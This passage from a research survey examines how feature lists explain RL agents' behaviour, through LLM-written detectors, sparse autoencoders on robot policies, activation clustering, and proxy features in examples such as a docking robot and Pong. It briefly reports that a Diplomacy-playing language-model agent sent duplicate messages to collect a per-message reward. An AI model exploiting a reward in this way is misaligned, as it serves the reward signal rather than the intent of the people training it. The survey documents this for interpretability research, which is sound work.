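The one remaining manual step is adapting the code for features that need several frames so that it works with the small network. This is a minor task, since in Skiing the code only subtracts one position from another.

The descriptions of the environments contribute much more. The Skiing description explains that a gate is the space between two poles and says to ignore gates and trees above the skier. The Highway description says that vehicles close ahead or in neighbouring lanes are the most immediate risk when changing lanes, and recommends watching how they move. GPT-4o's list contains the positions and speeds of these vehicles. General instructions also tell the model that the closest obstacle is usually the one that matters. An expert has therefore supplied much of the feature list in prose instead of code. Prose is easier to write, but the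 resulting list doesn't show which features the model would list without this help, and it may also omit anything the expert overlooked in the description.

Both language models date from 2024, and newer models write code more reliably, so the failure rates above are probably out of date. Even a better model's detectors would have to be compared with something other than generated code to find out whether they are right.

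### Checking a model's labels against people's

Recent evidence on this comes from image classifiers rather than agents. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) discusses classifiers that first detect features such as "red" and "round" and then use them to recognise, say, an apple. Researchers often have a language model list the features and a vision-language model label them in the training images. The paper reports that an earlier study led by Debole found that features learned from these labels can be substantially worse than features learned from expert labels, although the classifiers recognise objects about as well. If a classifier's "red" includes what people call orange, the explanation "this is an apple because it is red" misleads them, and the classifier's accuracy does not reveal the problem. iTRACE's researchers also judged features indirectly, by how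 well the agent played.

Debole and colleagues propose adding expert labels for a small part of the data. A vision-language model converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar examples, then extends the experts' labels to other images. It measures the similarity of two images with embeddings z and z′ as

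$$K(z,z') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

where α and ρ are constants fitted to the data. At a distance of ρ, the similarity is 61% of its maximum, and at three times that distance it is about 1%. Expert labels therefore influence mainly nearby images. The method also shows how uncertain each prediction is, which helps decide which features an expert should label next. Tests covered four datasets, and the researchers report more accurate features than with a vision-language model's labels alone, even when experts labelled only 1% of the data. The same approach could provide iTRACE with the human labels it lacks, though somebody would have to test it on an agent's frames.

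Even if nobody checks the labels, a method can use them in a way that tolerates errors. In *CDE*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) give GPT-4 a task, such as opening a microwave door, and it names the relevant object, in this case the door handle. An image model then marks the handle's pixels in frames from a camera on the robot's wrist. The robot learns to predict these marks rather than receiving them as input, and it gets an extra reward where its predictions are poor, which encourages it to explore unfamiliar views of the handle. With automatically generated marks, CDE did better than all the compared methods on four of five simulated tasks. Mao and colleagues attribute this partly to the robot not acting directly on the marks, which reduces the effect of errors in them.

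A robot that learned from some wrong marks may still open the door, but the same errors can make an explanation of its behavior false. For example, the statement that the robot moved because it saw the handle is false if the marked pixels belonged to something else.

### Clusters of activations

One can also look for features in what the agent's own network computes, instead of asking another model which features matter. Each layer turns a state into a list of numbers, called activations. States that the network processes similarly have similar activations, so groups of such states may correspond to distinctions the agent makes, including some that people have no word for.

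Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, tried this with agents that play Go on a 7×7 board. Their networks turn each position into 128 numbers, called activations. The K-means algorithm uses these to sort the positions into 64 clusters. It starts with 64 centres, assigns every position to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its positions, and repeats the last two steps. With only two activations per position and centres at (0, 0) and (4, 4), a position with activations (1, 2) would be 2.2 from the first centre and 3.6 from the second, so it would join the first cluster.

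Pravetz then trained new policies that receive only the cluster number instead of the board. The policy based on the strongest agent won 99.1% of its games against the program GnuGo, compared with 98.5% for the original agent.

Pravetz tested whether the clusters influence decisions by replacing the cluster number with a different one in 2,500 cases. The new policy's move changed in 69.4% of them. Pravetz concludes that the clusters cause the agent's behaviour rather than merely correlate with it. But the cluster number is the new policy's only description of the board, so the percentage just measures how often two clusters lead to different moves. It doesn't show that the original agent relied on these groupings.

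A second experiment replaced the policy's moves with random ones in one cluster at a time. Random moves in cluster 16, which contained 15.4% of positions, reduced the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. In cluster 47, the most common with 33.0% of positions, they reduced it only to 90.6%, so how often a feature occurs is a poor guide to how much it matters.

Even a win rate of 99.1% is weak evidence that the 64 clusters capture what matters in Go. Another agent had learned by imitating GnuGo, and its network put every position that came up in play into the same cluster. Its restricted policy therefore had the same information at every turn, yet on such a small board it still beat GnuGo in 98% of its games.

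The method failed in Breakout, the game in which a ball knocks out bricks. An agent that had earned 15.1 points per life earned 0.3 when restricted to clusters, the same as random play. This poor result showed that the clusters were an incomplete feature list. Pravetz explains that the right move depends on the ball's speed and direction, while the clusters group frames that look similar but require opposite moves.

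The clusters also have no names, so an explanation such as "The agent moved here because the position belongs to cluster 16" means nothing to a player. Pravetz leaves adding descriptions in ordinary language to future work.

### Sparse autoencoders

A state belongs to only one cluster, but it can have many properties at once. For example, a robot's gripper may be open, near a bowl and moving down. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that instead represents activations as a combination of features.

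It is needed because individual activations rarely have a clear meaning. A network represents more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes parts of several quantities, and each quantity affects several numbers. Researchers call this superposition. An autoencoder learns a larger set of directions and tries to rebuild each list of activations, x, from only a few of them:

$$\hat{x} = b + \alpha_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 u_2 + \dots$$

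Each u is the direction of one feature, and the α beside it is how strongly the feature is on, which is zero for most features at any moment. The vector b is a constant. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \dots)$$

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features or using them strongly. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

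Suppose x is (3, 4), b is zero, and the autoencoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild x exactly either as 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), with a total strength of 7, or as 5 times (0.6, 0.8), with a total strength of 5. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature. This is desirable if (0.6, 0.8) stands for one quantity, such as how close the gripper is to the bowl. But if the policy represents two quantities that usually rise together, the same penalty can merge them into one feature.

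*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to three policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. One of these policies, OpenVLA, has 4,096 activations at each position in the layer the researchers studied. Its autoencoder has 16,384 features, and the researchers adjusted λ so that about 50 are on at a time. On one set of tasks, these features left 19.5% of the variation in the activations unexplained, so even naming every feature perfectly would not cover everything the layer computes.

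### Testing names on new attempts

In earlier work, a person usually named a feature by looking at the examples in which it was strongest and finding what they had in common. Such a name may fit only those examples. Ahmed and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues (2026) found that most features of robot policies were memorised, meaning that they responded to a narrow set of recordings. At most one feature in ten was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200 was. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this result to the procedure, which averaged all the activations of a frame and never tested the names on other recordings.

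Their own procedure starts from a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". The simulator records when each concept is true. A concept can become a feature's name if it meets three conditions:

- It is true at least 90% of the times the feature is on. This share is the name's precision.
- The feature is on in at least 5% of the cases where the concept is true. This share is its recall.
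- The feature has been on at least 50 times.

For example, suppose the gripper is about to close in 1,000 cases, and a feature is active 100 times, 93 of them in those cases. The precision is 0.93 and the recall is 0.093, so "gripper closing next" qualifies as a name for the feature. If several concepts qualify, the one with the highest recall becomes its name.

The name then has to meet the same conditions in attempts that weren't used to choose it. The feature must also be on in at least five of these attempts, and no single attempt can account for more than half of the cases. For OpenVLA, the new attempts included unfamiliar starting positions and a new task.

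For comparison, Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to single activations and to random directions. The table shows how many concepts had at least one valid name for the other two policies. LingBot-VLA controls a two-armed robot, and its list had 74 concepts per task. The two figures for its autoencoders come from two training runs.

| Source of the features | LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | π₀.₅, four simulated tasks |
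|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 37 and 39 | 16 and 23 | 42 to 53 |
| Single activations | up to 29 | up to 14 | 13 to 16 |
| Random directions | 14 | 12 | 8 to 11 |

The contrast was sharper for OpenVLA. In tests from new starting positions, 15 to 31 features kept valid names for decisions and 13 to 28 kept valid names for states of the robot or objects, depending on the set of tasks. Single activations, random directions and an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of the policy produced no valid names.

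These comparisons are good evidence that most of the names did not arise by chance, although the margin in the bell task is small. They are weaker as an answer to Swann and colleagues, because even the highest counts for OpenVLA add up to only 59 of the 16,384 features (0.4%). The other features may respond to something general that was not on the list of concepts, but this test cannot show whether they do.

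The low recall requirement also makes it hard to interpret a feature that is off, because a feature can keep its name while being off in 95% of the cases where its concept is true. The researchers nevertheless have a language model write failure reports in which a concept counts as missing from the policy if its features never came on. When a physical robot stacked cups, closing the hand was the only decision about the next action that had a valid feature in the part of the network that processes the image and instruction. Yet simple classifiers trained on the same activations could identify the next action with a score of at least 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the network had the information even where the autoencoder had no named feature for it.

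A valid name also doesn't guarantee that the feature has the effect its name suggests. To test this, the researchers held a feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength while the policy controlled a simulated arm. For 12 of 14 movements in OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%, while forcing other features on had little effect. In π₀.₅, the features had the opposite effect. Forcing on the one named for movement along an axis reduced the share of such steps from 36% to 6%. Classifiers trained to predict the same movement also pointed the wrong way, so Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to how π₀.₅ encodes decisions rather than to a mistaken name.

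This procedure still depends on a human-written list, because people chose the concepts that can be used as names. The failure reports gave the right type of failure for only 15 of OpenVLA's 48 failures, which the researchers attribute to missing concepts for the phases of a task.

### Features that nobody listed

The main argument for extracting features is that nobody has to think of them first. For example, in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. The agent received a small reward for each message it sent in some phases of the game, and one extracted feature showed that it had learned to send duplicates. While investigating this, the researchers noticed that the agent was also writing duplicate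 entries in its diary, which earned it no reward. An expert who knew the reward might have listed repeated messages as a feature, but would have had little reason to list repeated diary entries.

Other features showed that the agent increasingly adopted the persona of Napoleon, including royal titles, and switched languages mid-conversation. Yan and colleagues also compared a successful training run with an unsuccessful one. One feature differed between the two runs from the sixth step, while their rewards did not diverge until the ninth. This feature represented correct use of the command that ends a phase of the game, which only the successful agent learned.

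Yan and colleagues took these features from a different language model that read the agent's transcripts, not from the agent's own network. They used an existing autoencoder for that model, with about 262,000 features. A feature that responds to royal titles shows that they appear in the agent's text, but not what made the agent write them. The method can therefore reveal unexpected behaviour without explaining the decision behind it.

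Most of the features were also not much use by themselves. To get a readable set, the researchers first looked for features whose strength changed during training. A language model then described each of these, rated how interesting it was and grouped features with similar descriptions. The Napoleon group, for example, combines four features, including ones for "empire" and royal titles.

In a test of the descriptions, language models read two short passages, one from early and one from late in training, and judged which came later. A description counted as useful if it reliably improved the answers. Descriptions of 9 of 20 single features and 26 of 29 groups were useful, compared with only 3 of 14 hypotheses from a language model that had read summaries of the games. Three experts also rated grouped features more helpful than single ones, at 0.85 versus 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1.

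Grouping may not fully explain the result, because the researchers discarded features with low interest ratings before grouping the rest. The test also favoured extracted features in general, because one of the two passages came from a place where the feature was active. It therefore shows whether a description helps to recognise a behaviour, not how common that behaviour is.

### Whether training again finds the same features

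K-means and sparse autoencoders both start from random values, so two runs on the same activations can produce different features. Discovering an unexpected feature matters less if it disappears when someone repeats the extraction, because an explanation that uses it could depend as much on those random values as on the agent.

Pravetz repeated the clustering of Go positions with three random starts and compared the results using two measures. The adjusted Rand index measures how consistently two clusterings place the same pairs of positions together or apart. It is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones, and here it was 0.214. Normalised mutual information measures how much information a position's cluster in one run gives about its cluster in another. It ranges from 0 to 1, and here it was 0.587.

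Pravetz concludes that the underlying structure is largely the same and only the numbering of the clusters is arbitrary. But the adjusted Rand index ignores the numbering, so the numbering cannot explain the low first score. Some of the disagreement may concern positions near the borders between clusters, as Pravetz suggests. However, the second score does not correct for agreement by chance, so it is weaker evidence of a shared structure than it appears. Cluster 16, whose removal cut the agent's wins by nearly half, comes from a single run, and other runs may not contain a similar cluster.

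Results were better for robot policies. Two autoencoders trained on OpenVLA from different starting points shared 81% to 83% of their named features, and 73% of these had the same name in both. On the physical robot, a second run recovered 86% to 100% of the features with valid names. Agreement was less consistent for LingBot-VLA. In the bell task, one run produced valid names for 16 concepts and the other for 23, even though both autoencoders reconstructed the activations almost equally well.

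These percentages cover only features that matched a concept on the researchers' list. One would expect such features to recur, since any policy that picks up bowls has to track its gripper. The case for extraction depends more on the features that matched nothing on the list, but Ahmed and colleagues do not report how many of those recurred.

When a feature is unexpected, it is therefore safer to look for the behaviour without the autoencoder. Yan and colleagues did this by using simple text patterns to search the transcripts for repeated messages and diary entries. This search finds the duplicates whether or not another autoencoder would have a feature for them.

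## What a missing or one-sided feature does to an explanation, and whether it can be detected

An explanation can attribute an agent's action only to features on its list, whether people or programs chose them. If the real cause of the action is not on the list, the explanation attributes the action to a proxy, a listed feature that varies with the real cause.

### A robot that docks when its battery is low

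Suppose a robot returns to its dock exactly when its battery is low. It works all day, so the battery is usually low by the evening. The feature list contains "evening" but nothing about the battery, and the explanation is "It docks because it is evening." The robot's records contain 100 decisions.

| Time | Battery | Decisions | What the robot does | What the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
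| Evening | low | 45 | docks | docks |
| Evening | charged | 5 | keeps working | docks |
| Morning | low | 5 | docks | keeps working |
| Morning | charged | 45 | keeps working | keeps working |

The explanation is right about 90 of the 100 decisions, so its fidelity is 90%. Now suppose somebody starts charging the robot every afternoon. The battery is then charged on all 50 evenings, and the robot keeps working. The explanation is wrong every evening and right on 45 of the 50 mornings, so its fidelity falls to 45%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

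The ten errors in the original records are a clue that the list is incomplete, because on five evenings the robot did something different from the other 45. But a reader could easily attribute the errors to noise, since many agents choose some actions at random. If the battery happened to be low on every recorded evening and charged on every recorded morning, fidelity would be 100%, and longer records of the same routine would not reveal the omission.

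High fidelity on recorded behaviour therefore can't rule out a proxy, but an experiment can. Engineers who suspect the battery could charge it in the evening and see whether the robot still docks. Even without that suspicion, they could change the listed feature, the clock. If they set it to evening in all 100 recorded states and leave everything else alone, the robot docks in the same 50 states as before. It docks in those 50 again if they set the clock to morning. The clock has no effect, although the robot docked on 90% of evenings and only 10% of mornings, so something must be missing from the list, though the experiment doesn't show what.

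The engineers have to change only the clock, because waiting until evening would also drain the battery. Changing one thing at a time is easy in most simulators, harder with a physical robot, and impossible if they have only old recordings.

Dividing the credit between features mathematically does not solve the problem. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) adapts a method from game theory that measures how much a prediction changes when each feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed. For example, suppose it is evening and the battery is low. With nothing known, the chance of docking is 50%. Knowing that it is evening raises it to 90%, so if "evening" is the only listed feature, it gets all 40 percentage points of credit. The method requires the listed features' shares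 to add up to the whole change they produce together, which leaves no share for an unlisted feature.

Adding the battery to the list may not be enough to correct the explanation, because the result also depends on how the calculation fills in unknown features. One approach fills them in from states that match the known features. Knowing that the battery is low then raises the calculated chance of docking to 100%, so "evening" adds nothing if it becomes known second. It adds 40 points if it becomes known first, so it gets 20 points on average, and the battery gets 30. Beechey and colleagues describe another common approach, which fills in unknown features from all states, regardless of what is known. It gives the battery all 50 points.

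### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball are a real case of this problem. Delfosse and colleagues discovered it by reading the decision tree of an agent trained on the full feature list. The agent chose moves by comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a short delay. When the researchers recorded 100,000 frames of random play and compared positions every ten frames, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide.

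The agents' scores in Pong did not show that features were missing. A game ends at 21 points, and agents with the full list of features won by an average of 17.2. Agents trained with the opponent and a few other features left off the list won by 17.5, and agents trained on pixels won by 16.4.

The difference appeared when the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Agents trained on the full list or on pixels dropped to the level of random play, while agents trained without the opponent on their list could play both versions. The drop alone doesn't prove that an agent relied on the opponent, because an agent may also fail when the picture looks unfamiliar. The decision tree provides much stronger evidence for the feature-based agents because it shows which comparison they made, but there is no such tree for agents trained on pixels.

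Saliency maps had suggested other explanations of how Pong agents play. Delfosse and colleagues made maps for agents trained on pixels, and these highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looks like a sensible way to play. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a Pong agent that won over 95% of the time and paid attention to little except its own paddle as the ball approached. The researchers concluded that it was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent. Neither result would lead a reader to expect the agent to fail when the opponent disappears.

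Others had suspected this problem before Delfosse and colleagues called it "previously unknown". *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) compared agents trained against two opponents. One always followed the ball. The other followed it only when it was approaching and otherwise moved up or down at random. Agents trained against the first opponent learned a better policy, but the researchers thought these agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was, and considered them unsuitable for playing against people. Delfosse and colleagues used the decision tree to show directly what the agent compared, and fixed the problem by removing the paddle from the list. Giving the agent extra reward for staying level with the ball also worked.

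The tree could reveal the problem only because the opponent's paddle was on the list. If the list had included only the agent's own paddle and the ball, an explanation would have attributed the agent's actions to the ball, which would have stood in for the opponent's paddle. Leaving out the opponent's paddle therefore improves a policy that can act only on the listed features, because the policy has to learn to use the ball, but it hides the fault when the explanation is of an already trained agent.

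### How a list becomes one-sided

People who write a feature list tend to think about how the task should be done. Delfosse and colleagues removed the features they considered unimportant for mastering each game. That makes sense when building an agent, but doing the same to explain an existing agent removes the evidence of anything odd it has learned. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) expect that lists from experts or labelled datasets will usually leave out relevant causes.

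Asking several experts can help, depending on how they resolve disagreements. Suppose a maintenance engineer wants to describe the docking robot by its battery, its motor temperature and the time of day, while the building's manager wants the time of day, the number of visitors and the floor. If they keep only the features both accept, the list contains just the time of day, which is the proxy. If they keep every feature, the list includes the battery, but a search for a short explanation may still pick the time of day if it fits the records equally well.

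Experts may also know what matters without being able to define it. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) make this point about fields such as surgery and cosmology in *The FIX Benchmark*, and add that different users need different features. Their benchmark measures how closely automatically extracted groups of pixels or words match the ones experts use. For two of its six datasets, experts marked the groups by hand, and an extracted group's score is the size of its overlap with the best-matching expert group divided by the size of their union. The experts' own groups get a perfect score by definition, provided they cover the whole input. A high score therefore shows that the extracted features match the experts' categories, but not whether a model uses those categories.

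Some features stay on a list mainly because a detector for them exists. The detector in SCoBots finds objects, so in the game Ms. Pac-Man it could list the ghosts but not the walls of the maze, a limitation that Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge. An explanation of why the agent turned at a wall could mention a nearby ghost but not the wall. To keep the lists manageable, the researchers also kept only the two nearest objects in Skiing and Kangaroo and the four nearest in Bowling and Freeway. If the agent reacted to anything further away, an explanation would have to attribute the reaction to something closer.

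Medical data has the same problem. To explain a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, Sani and colleagues used seven findings that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. They note that the scanner's settings might also be informative, but the dataset did not include them. If a hospital scanned its sickest patients on a different machine, the program could learn to recognise the machine, and an explanation limited to the seven findings would name one of them instead of the machine.

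### What the completeness score can detect

The completeness score is the share of a model's advantage over guessing that the listed features can reproduce. To find the best predictions the features allow, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to reconstruct the activations of one of the model's layers from the feature values. The model's later layers then turned these activations into an answer. They kept those later layers unchanged so that the score would depend on the model they were explaining, and because training only the small network is quicker.

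For the docking robot, the correct answer can be the action it took. The robot's own policy is then always right, predictions based on "evening" are right 90% of the time, and guessing is right 50% of the time. The score is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, which correctly indicates that something is missing. If the battery had been low on every recorded evening and no morning, the score would have been 1, even though the list would still be missing battery level.

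*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows why. For a single true-or-false feature c and a model h whose output is either +1 or −1, the only part of the score that depends on the feature equals

$$\frac12 + \frac12 \sum_{\ell} \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid c(x)=\ell]\,\big| \cdot P(c(x)=\ell)$$

where ℓ runs over the feature's two values. If docking counts as +1 and working as −1, the robot's average output is (45 − 5)/50 = 0.8 in the evening and −0.8 in the morning. Each half of the day has a probability of 0.5, so the result is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, the accuracy found above. The formula contains only averages over inputs that occurred. It has no term for what the robot would do if the feature changed, so it measures association and cannot distinguish a cause from a perfect proxy.

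The score also gives little weight to rare decisions. If a missing feature changes one decision in a hundred, and guessing is right half the time, the score can still be 0.98, even if that one decision is an emergency stop.

Yeh and colleagues also used the score to search for features. They generated images containing some of 15 shapes, of which only five determined the correct labels. People looked at examples of the features each method found and identified the shapes. A method that looked for features with a high completeness score found all five relevant shapes, while four other methods found between 2.75 and 3.9 on average. But each shape appeared independently of the others with a probability of one half, so no shape could act as a proxy for another. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the score helps to find missing features that have no proxy on the list, but it does not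 test the harder case in which they do.

### Signs of an unlisted cause in the records

Records can sometimes reveal a proxy without an experiment if the list contains other features related to it. Sani and colleagues use the FCI algorithm, which tests which features remain associated once others are held fixed. It then reports whether a feature is a cause of the model's output, shares an unlisted cause with it, or could be either.

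They tested this on 5,000 simulated images of bars, circles and rectangles. The behaviour to be predicted depended only on vertical bars and circles. Circles and horizontal bars made rectangles more common, but rectangles had no effect on the behaviour. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the behaviour from the pixels, then left circles off the feature list. Rectangles then looked important because they often appeared with circles.

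The horizontal bars show that rectangles are only a proxy. Horizontal bars lead to more rectangles, so if rectangles caused the network's response, horizontal bars should also be associated with more responses. Once the vertical bars are held fixed, they are not. The association between rectangles and responses must therefore come from something else, and the algorithm correctly reported an unlisted common cause. It did not identify the circles, but it did show that a feature was missing and which listed feature was being credited with its effect.

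The method works only if the list includes a feature that serves the same role as the horizontal bars. For a robot with "evening" as its only listed feature, the algorithm could not determine whether evening was a cause or a proxy. The method also relies on statistical tests that can give wrong results, so for real images the researchers repeated the analysis on 50 or 100 resampled versions of the data. In the X-ray data, the method identified three of the seven findings as likely causes of the program's diagnosis. All three are clinically relevant to pneumonia, but this is not a test of the method because nobody knew what the program really used.

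Sani and colleagues assume that a model's output cannot affect the features. This is reasonable when the input is a photograph, but an agent's action can change the features of the next state. When a robot docks, for example, its battery charges. Anyone applying the method to an agent would have to keep track of whether each feature was recorded before or after the action.

The researchers agree that experiments would be the natural way to check such results. They mention a commercial program for detecting skin cancer, which other researchers tested on the same images with and without violet highlighting. The highlighting, which a list of medical features would not normally include, significantly changed how likely the program was to classify a spot as cancerous.

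### Retraining on different features

Another way to look for an omission is to train a new agent on only the listed features. If its reward is much lower, the list lacks something the task requires. If its reward is not lower, the list may still omit features the original agent uses, because retraining only shows which features are enough to do the task. In Pong, agents trained without the opponent's paddle as a feature won by as much as agents trained with it, even though the agents that had the feature depended on it. Abstraction error can reveal an omission that hardly affects the average reward, since it depends on the worst pair of states, but it too covers only the states someone has recorded.

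Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, combine retraining with experiments. They look for what they call causal confusion, meaning that an agent relies on a correlation that does not always hold. Their method has four steps:

1. Find critical states, which are those with a higher value than any state the agent can reach in one step. These are often moments when the agent is about to complete part of its task.
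2. Train one neural network to act on many different subsets of the features. Each training episode uses a random subset and hides the other features, and the network also receives a code for which ones it can see.
3. Starting from each critical state, force one feature to a different value to create a test environment.
4. Let the original policy and the policy for each subset act for a few steps there. If one of the subset policies earns much more than the original, flag the state.

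The comparison in the last step is necessary because changing a feature may make the task impossible. In that case, every policy fails and the method flags nothing.

To save time, the third step keeps only unfamiliar states. If a state occurs n times in the agent's records, its novelty is 1/√n, or 1 if it never occurs. The researchers required a novelty above 0.9, and a state seen twice has a novelty of 0.71, so they tested only states that the agent had seen at most once.

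In one experiment, an agent driving a taxi had to pick up a passenger and take them to a destination. The researchers added a description of the passenger that usually matched the destination, and gave the agent random values for the destination during training, so that it learned to rely on the description. The method found 16 critical states and tested about nine environments for each. It flagged four states, one for each possible destination, in which the taxi was about to drop off its passenger. It flagged no pick-ups, where the destination makes no difference.

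In the second experiment, a car learned to copy the vehicle ahead and ignore the traffic light. The method flagged one of two critical states, in which the vehicle ahead drove through a red light. This case also shows why one list may not suit a whole policy, since the movement of the vehicle ahead is misleading at a red light but necessary for avoiding a collision at a green one. After Gajcin and Dusparic retrained both agents to use different features in different situations, the method no longer flagged any states.

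The researchers planted both faults and chose the feature subsets by hand. They tried four of the 32 possible subsets of the taxi's five features, and three of the 64 for the car. With 20 features, there would be over a million subsets. The researchers describe the work as exploratory, and some steps still require a person to inspect the results.

The method catches an agent that relies on the wrong one of two features if both are on the list, but it would miss the fault if the right one were absent. For example, if the taxi's list had no destination, no subset of the remaining features would be enough for a policy to determine where to go when the description was misleading, so every policy would fail. The method would treat the task as impossible and flag nothing.

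It also looks for faults in the agent rather than in the explanation. The docking robot sensibly goes to its dock when its battery is low, so there is no causal confusion to find, but the explanation "It docks because it is evening" is still false.

### Residual channels

A policy can also receive information that the feature list misses through a separate input. Delfosse and colleagues describe a design by Zabounidis and colleagues (2023) for several agents acting together, in which the part that chooses actions receives the listed features and, optionally, extra unnamed numbers called a residual. The agents trained more reliably and needed less experience than agents without the bottleneck of named features, and their scores remained competitive.

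Researchers can use a residual to measure what the list of features leaves out. Suppose the docking robot's only listed feature is "evening", and it learns to represent its battery level in the residual. The best prediction of its actions is right 100% of the time with the residual and 90% without it. This small gap makes the list look nearly complete, because "evening" is correlated with the battery level. Researchers can see more clearly what the robot relies on by swapping values between randomly chosen pairs of decisions. Swapping the residuals changes the robot's action about half the time, while swapping the values of "evening" never does, so the robot acts entirely on the unnamed residual.

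This test can catch a missing feature that nobody suspected, even if a listed feature is a good proxy for it, as long as the agent uses the residual. But an agent may use the residual even when no feature is missing, because the residual could improve its decisions by supplying correct values for listed features that were detected wrongly. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) trained a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will change, to detect predicates such as whether a mug is in the microwave. On a set of robot tasks, the detectors were right 91.9% of the time on average, so about one value in twelve was wrong.

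An unused residual does not prove that the list is complete either. The named features may carry information beyond what their names describe, which would make the residual unnecessary.

The main objection is that the residual has no explanation. A robot's owner learns nothing from "The robot docked because the third unnamed number was high", and the more an agent relies on such numbers, the less of its behaviour the named features explain. Delfosse and colleagues left a residual out of SCoBots for this reason and let users add functions to the list instead, but users must first know that something is missing.

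A residual could help with that if engineers used it only during development. They could look at the robot's decisions that "evening" alone gets wrong, the five evenings when it kept working and the five mornings when it docked. Comparing these with ordinary evenings and mornings might lead someone to think of the battery. They could then add the battery to the list, retrain the robot, and check whether swapping the residuals still changes what the robot does.

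## Whether a feature means to the reader what it measures

A feature list can be complete and still mislead people who misunderstand the names on it. Suppose a robot stops whenever a person comes within 1 metre, and its explanation is "I stopped because a person was near." Someone who considers 2 metres near will expect the robot to stop sooner than it does, even though the explanation is true by the robot's definition.

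The word "ambiguous", as used so far, covers three faults that need different repairs:

- The name has a vague boundary. "Near" does not settle whether a person 1.5 metres away counts.
- The name has two readings. "On the left" can mean the robot's left or the viewer's.
- The detector computes something other than what the name says. A detector for "person near" might also respond to a warm radiator.

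### Vague names, double readings and wrong detectors

Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, examine the instructions people give to robots, but their distinctions also apply to the explanations people get back. "Clean this table thoroughly" is vague because it doesn't specify how clean the table must be. "Pick up the apple on the table" is ambiguous if there are several apples. "Move closer to the table" is both vague and ambiguous in a room with more than one table, since knowing which table is meant doesn't settle how close to move.

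Sun and colleagues find that researchers often confuse these terms or use them interchangeably, and that a method may handle one problem and overlook another. For example, KnowNo, a planning system for robots that ask for help, handles incomplete knowledge and instructions with several possible meanings, but not vague instructions.

An ambiguous feature name is easy to miss because its two meanings often agree. If the robot faces away from the viewer, its left is also the viewer's left, and the two differ only when it turns around. Naming the feature "on the robot's left" would help, but a more exact threshold would not.

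In the policy graphs for the cooking game Overcooked, most readers would take "Pot: left" to mean that the pot is on the left, but the feature gives the agent's next step towards the pot. If a counter is in the way, the pot could be on the right.

In the list of features for a car in city traffic, someone standing right behind the car is not "nearby", because the front camera cannot detect them. A reader can at least look up that definition. A trained detector has no written definition, so the only way to find out what it responds to is to test it.

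A feature detector's overall accuracy can mislead. Suppose engineers test a detector for "person near" on 100 states. It reports a person in ten of them but mistakes a radiator for a person in five of those, and it is right about the other 90 states. Its accuracy is 95%, yet if the robot stops whenever the detector reports a person, half of the robot's explanations for stopping are false.

### How a threshold changes an explanation

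Suppose a robot has recorded six encounters with people, some in a narrow corridor and some in a large hall.

| State | Distance to person | In the corridor | What the robot does | "Near" if under 1 m | "Near" if under 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 m | true | stops | true | true |
| 2 | 0.8 m | true | stops | true | true |
| 3 | 1.4 m | false | keeps going | false | true |
| 4 | 1.7 m | false | keeps going | false | true |
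| 5 | 2.5 m | true | keeps going | false | false |
| 6 | 3.0 m | false | keeps going | false | false |

With a threshold of 1 metre, "near" is true in exactly the two states where the robot stops, so the shortest correct explanation is "I stop when a person is near." With a threshold of 2 metres, "near" is also true in states 3 and 4, where the robot doesn't stop, so the explanation needs another condition. Being in the corridor happens to exclude those two states, and the explanation becomes "I stop when a person is near and I am in the corridor." The policy is the same in both cases, and both explanations fit every recorded state.

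The second explanation is wrong about the corridor. The robot would also stop for someone half a metre away in the hall, but nobody came that close there. The feature no longer separates short distances from medium ones, so the explanation uses the corridor as a proxy for that difference. A reader might conclude that the robot is dangerous in the hall, although it behaves the same way in both places.

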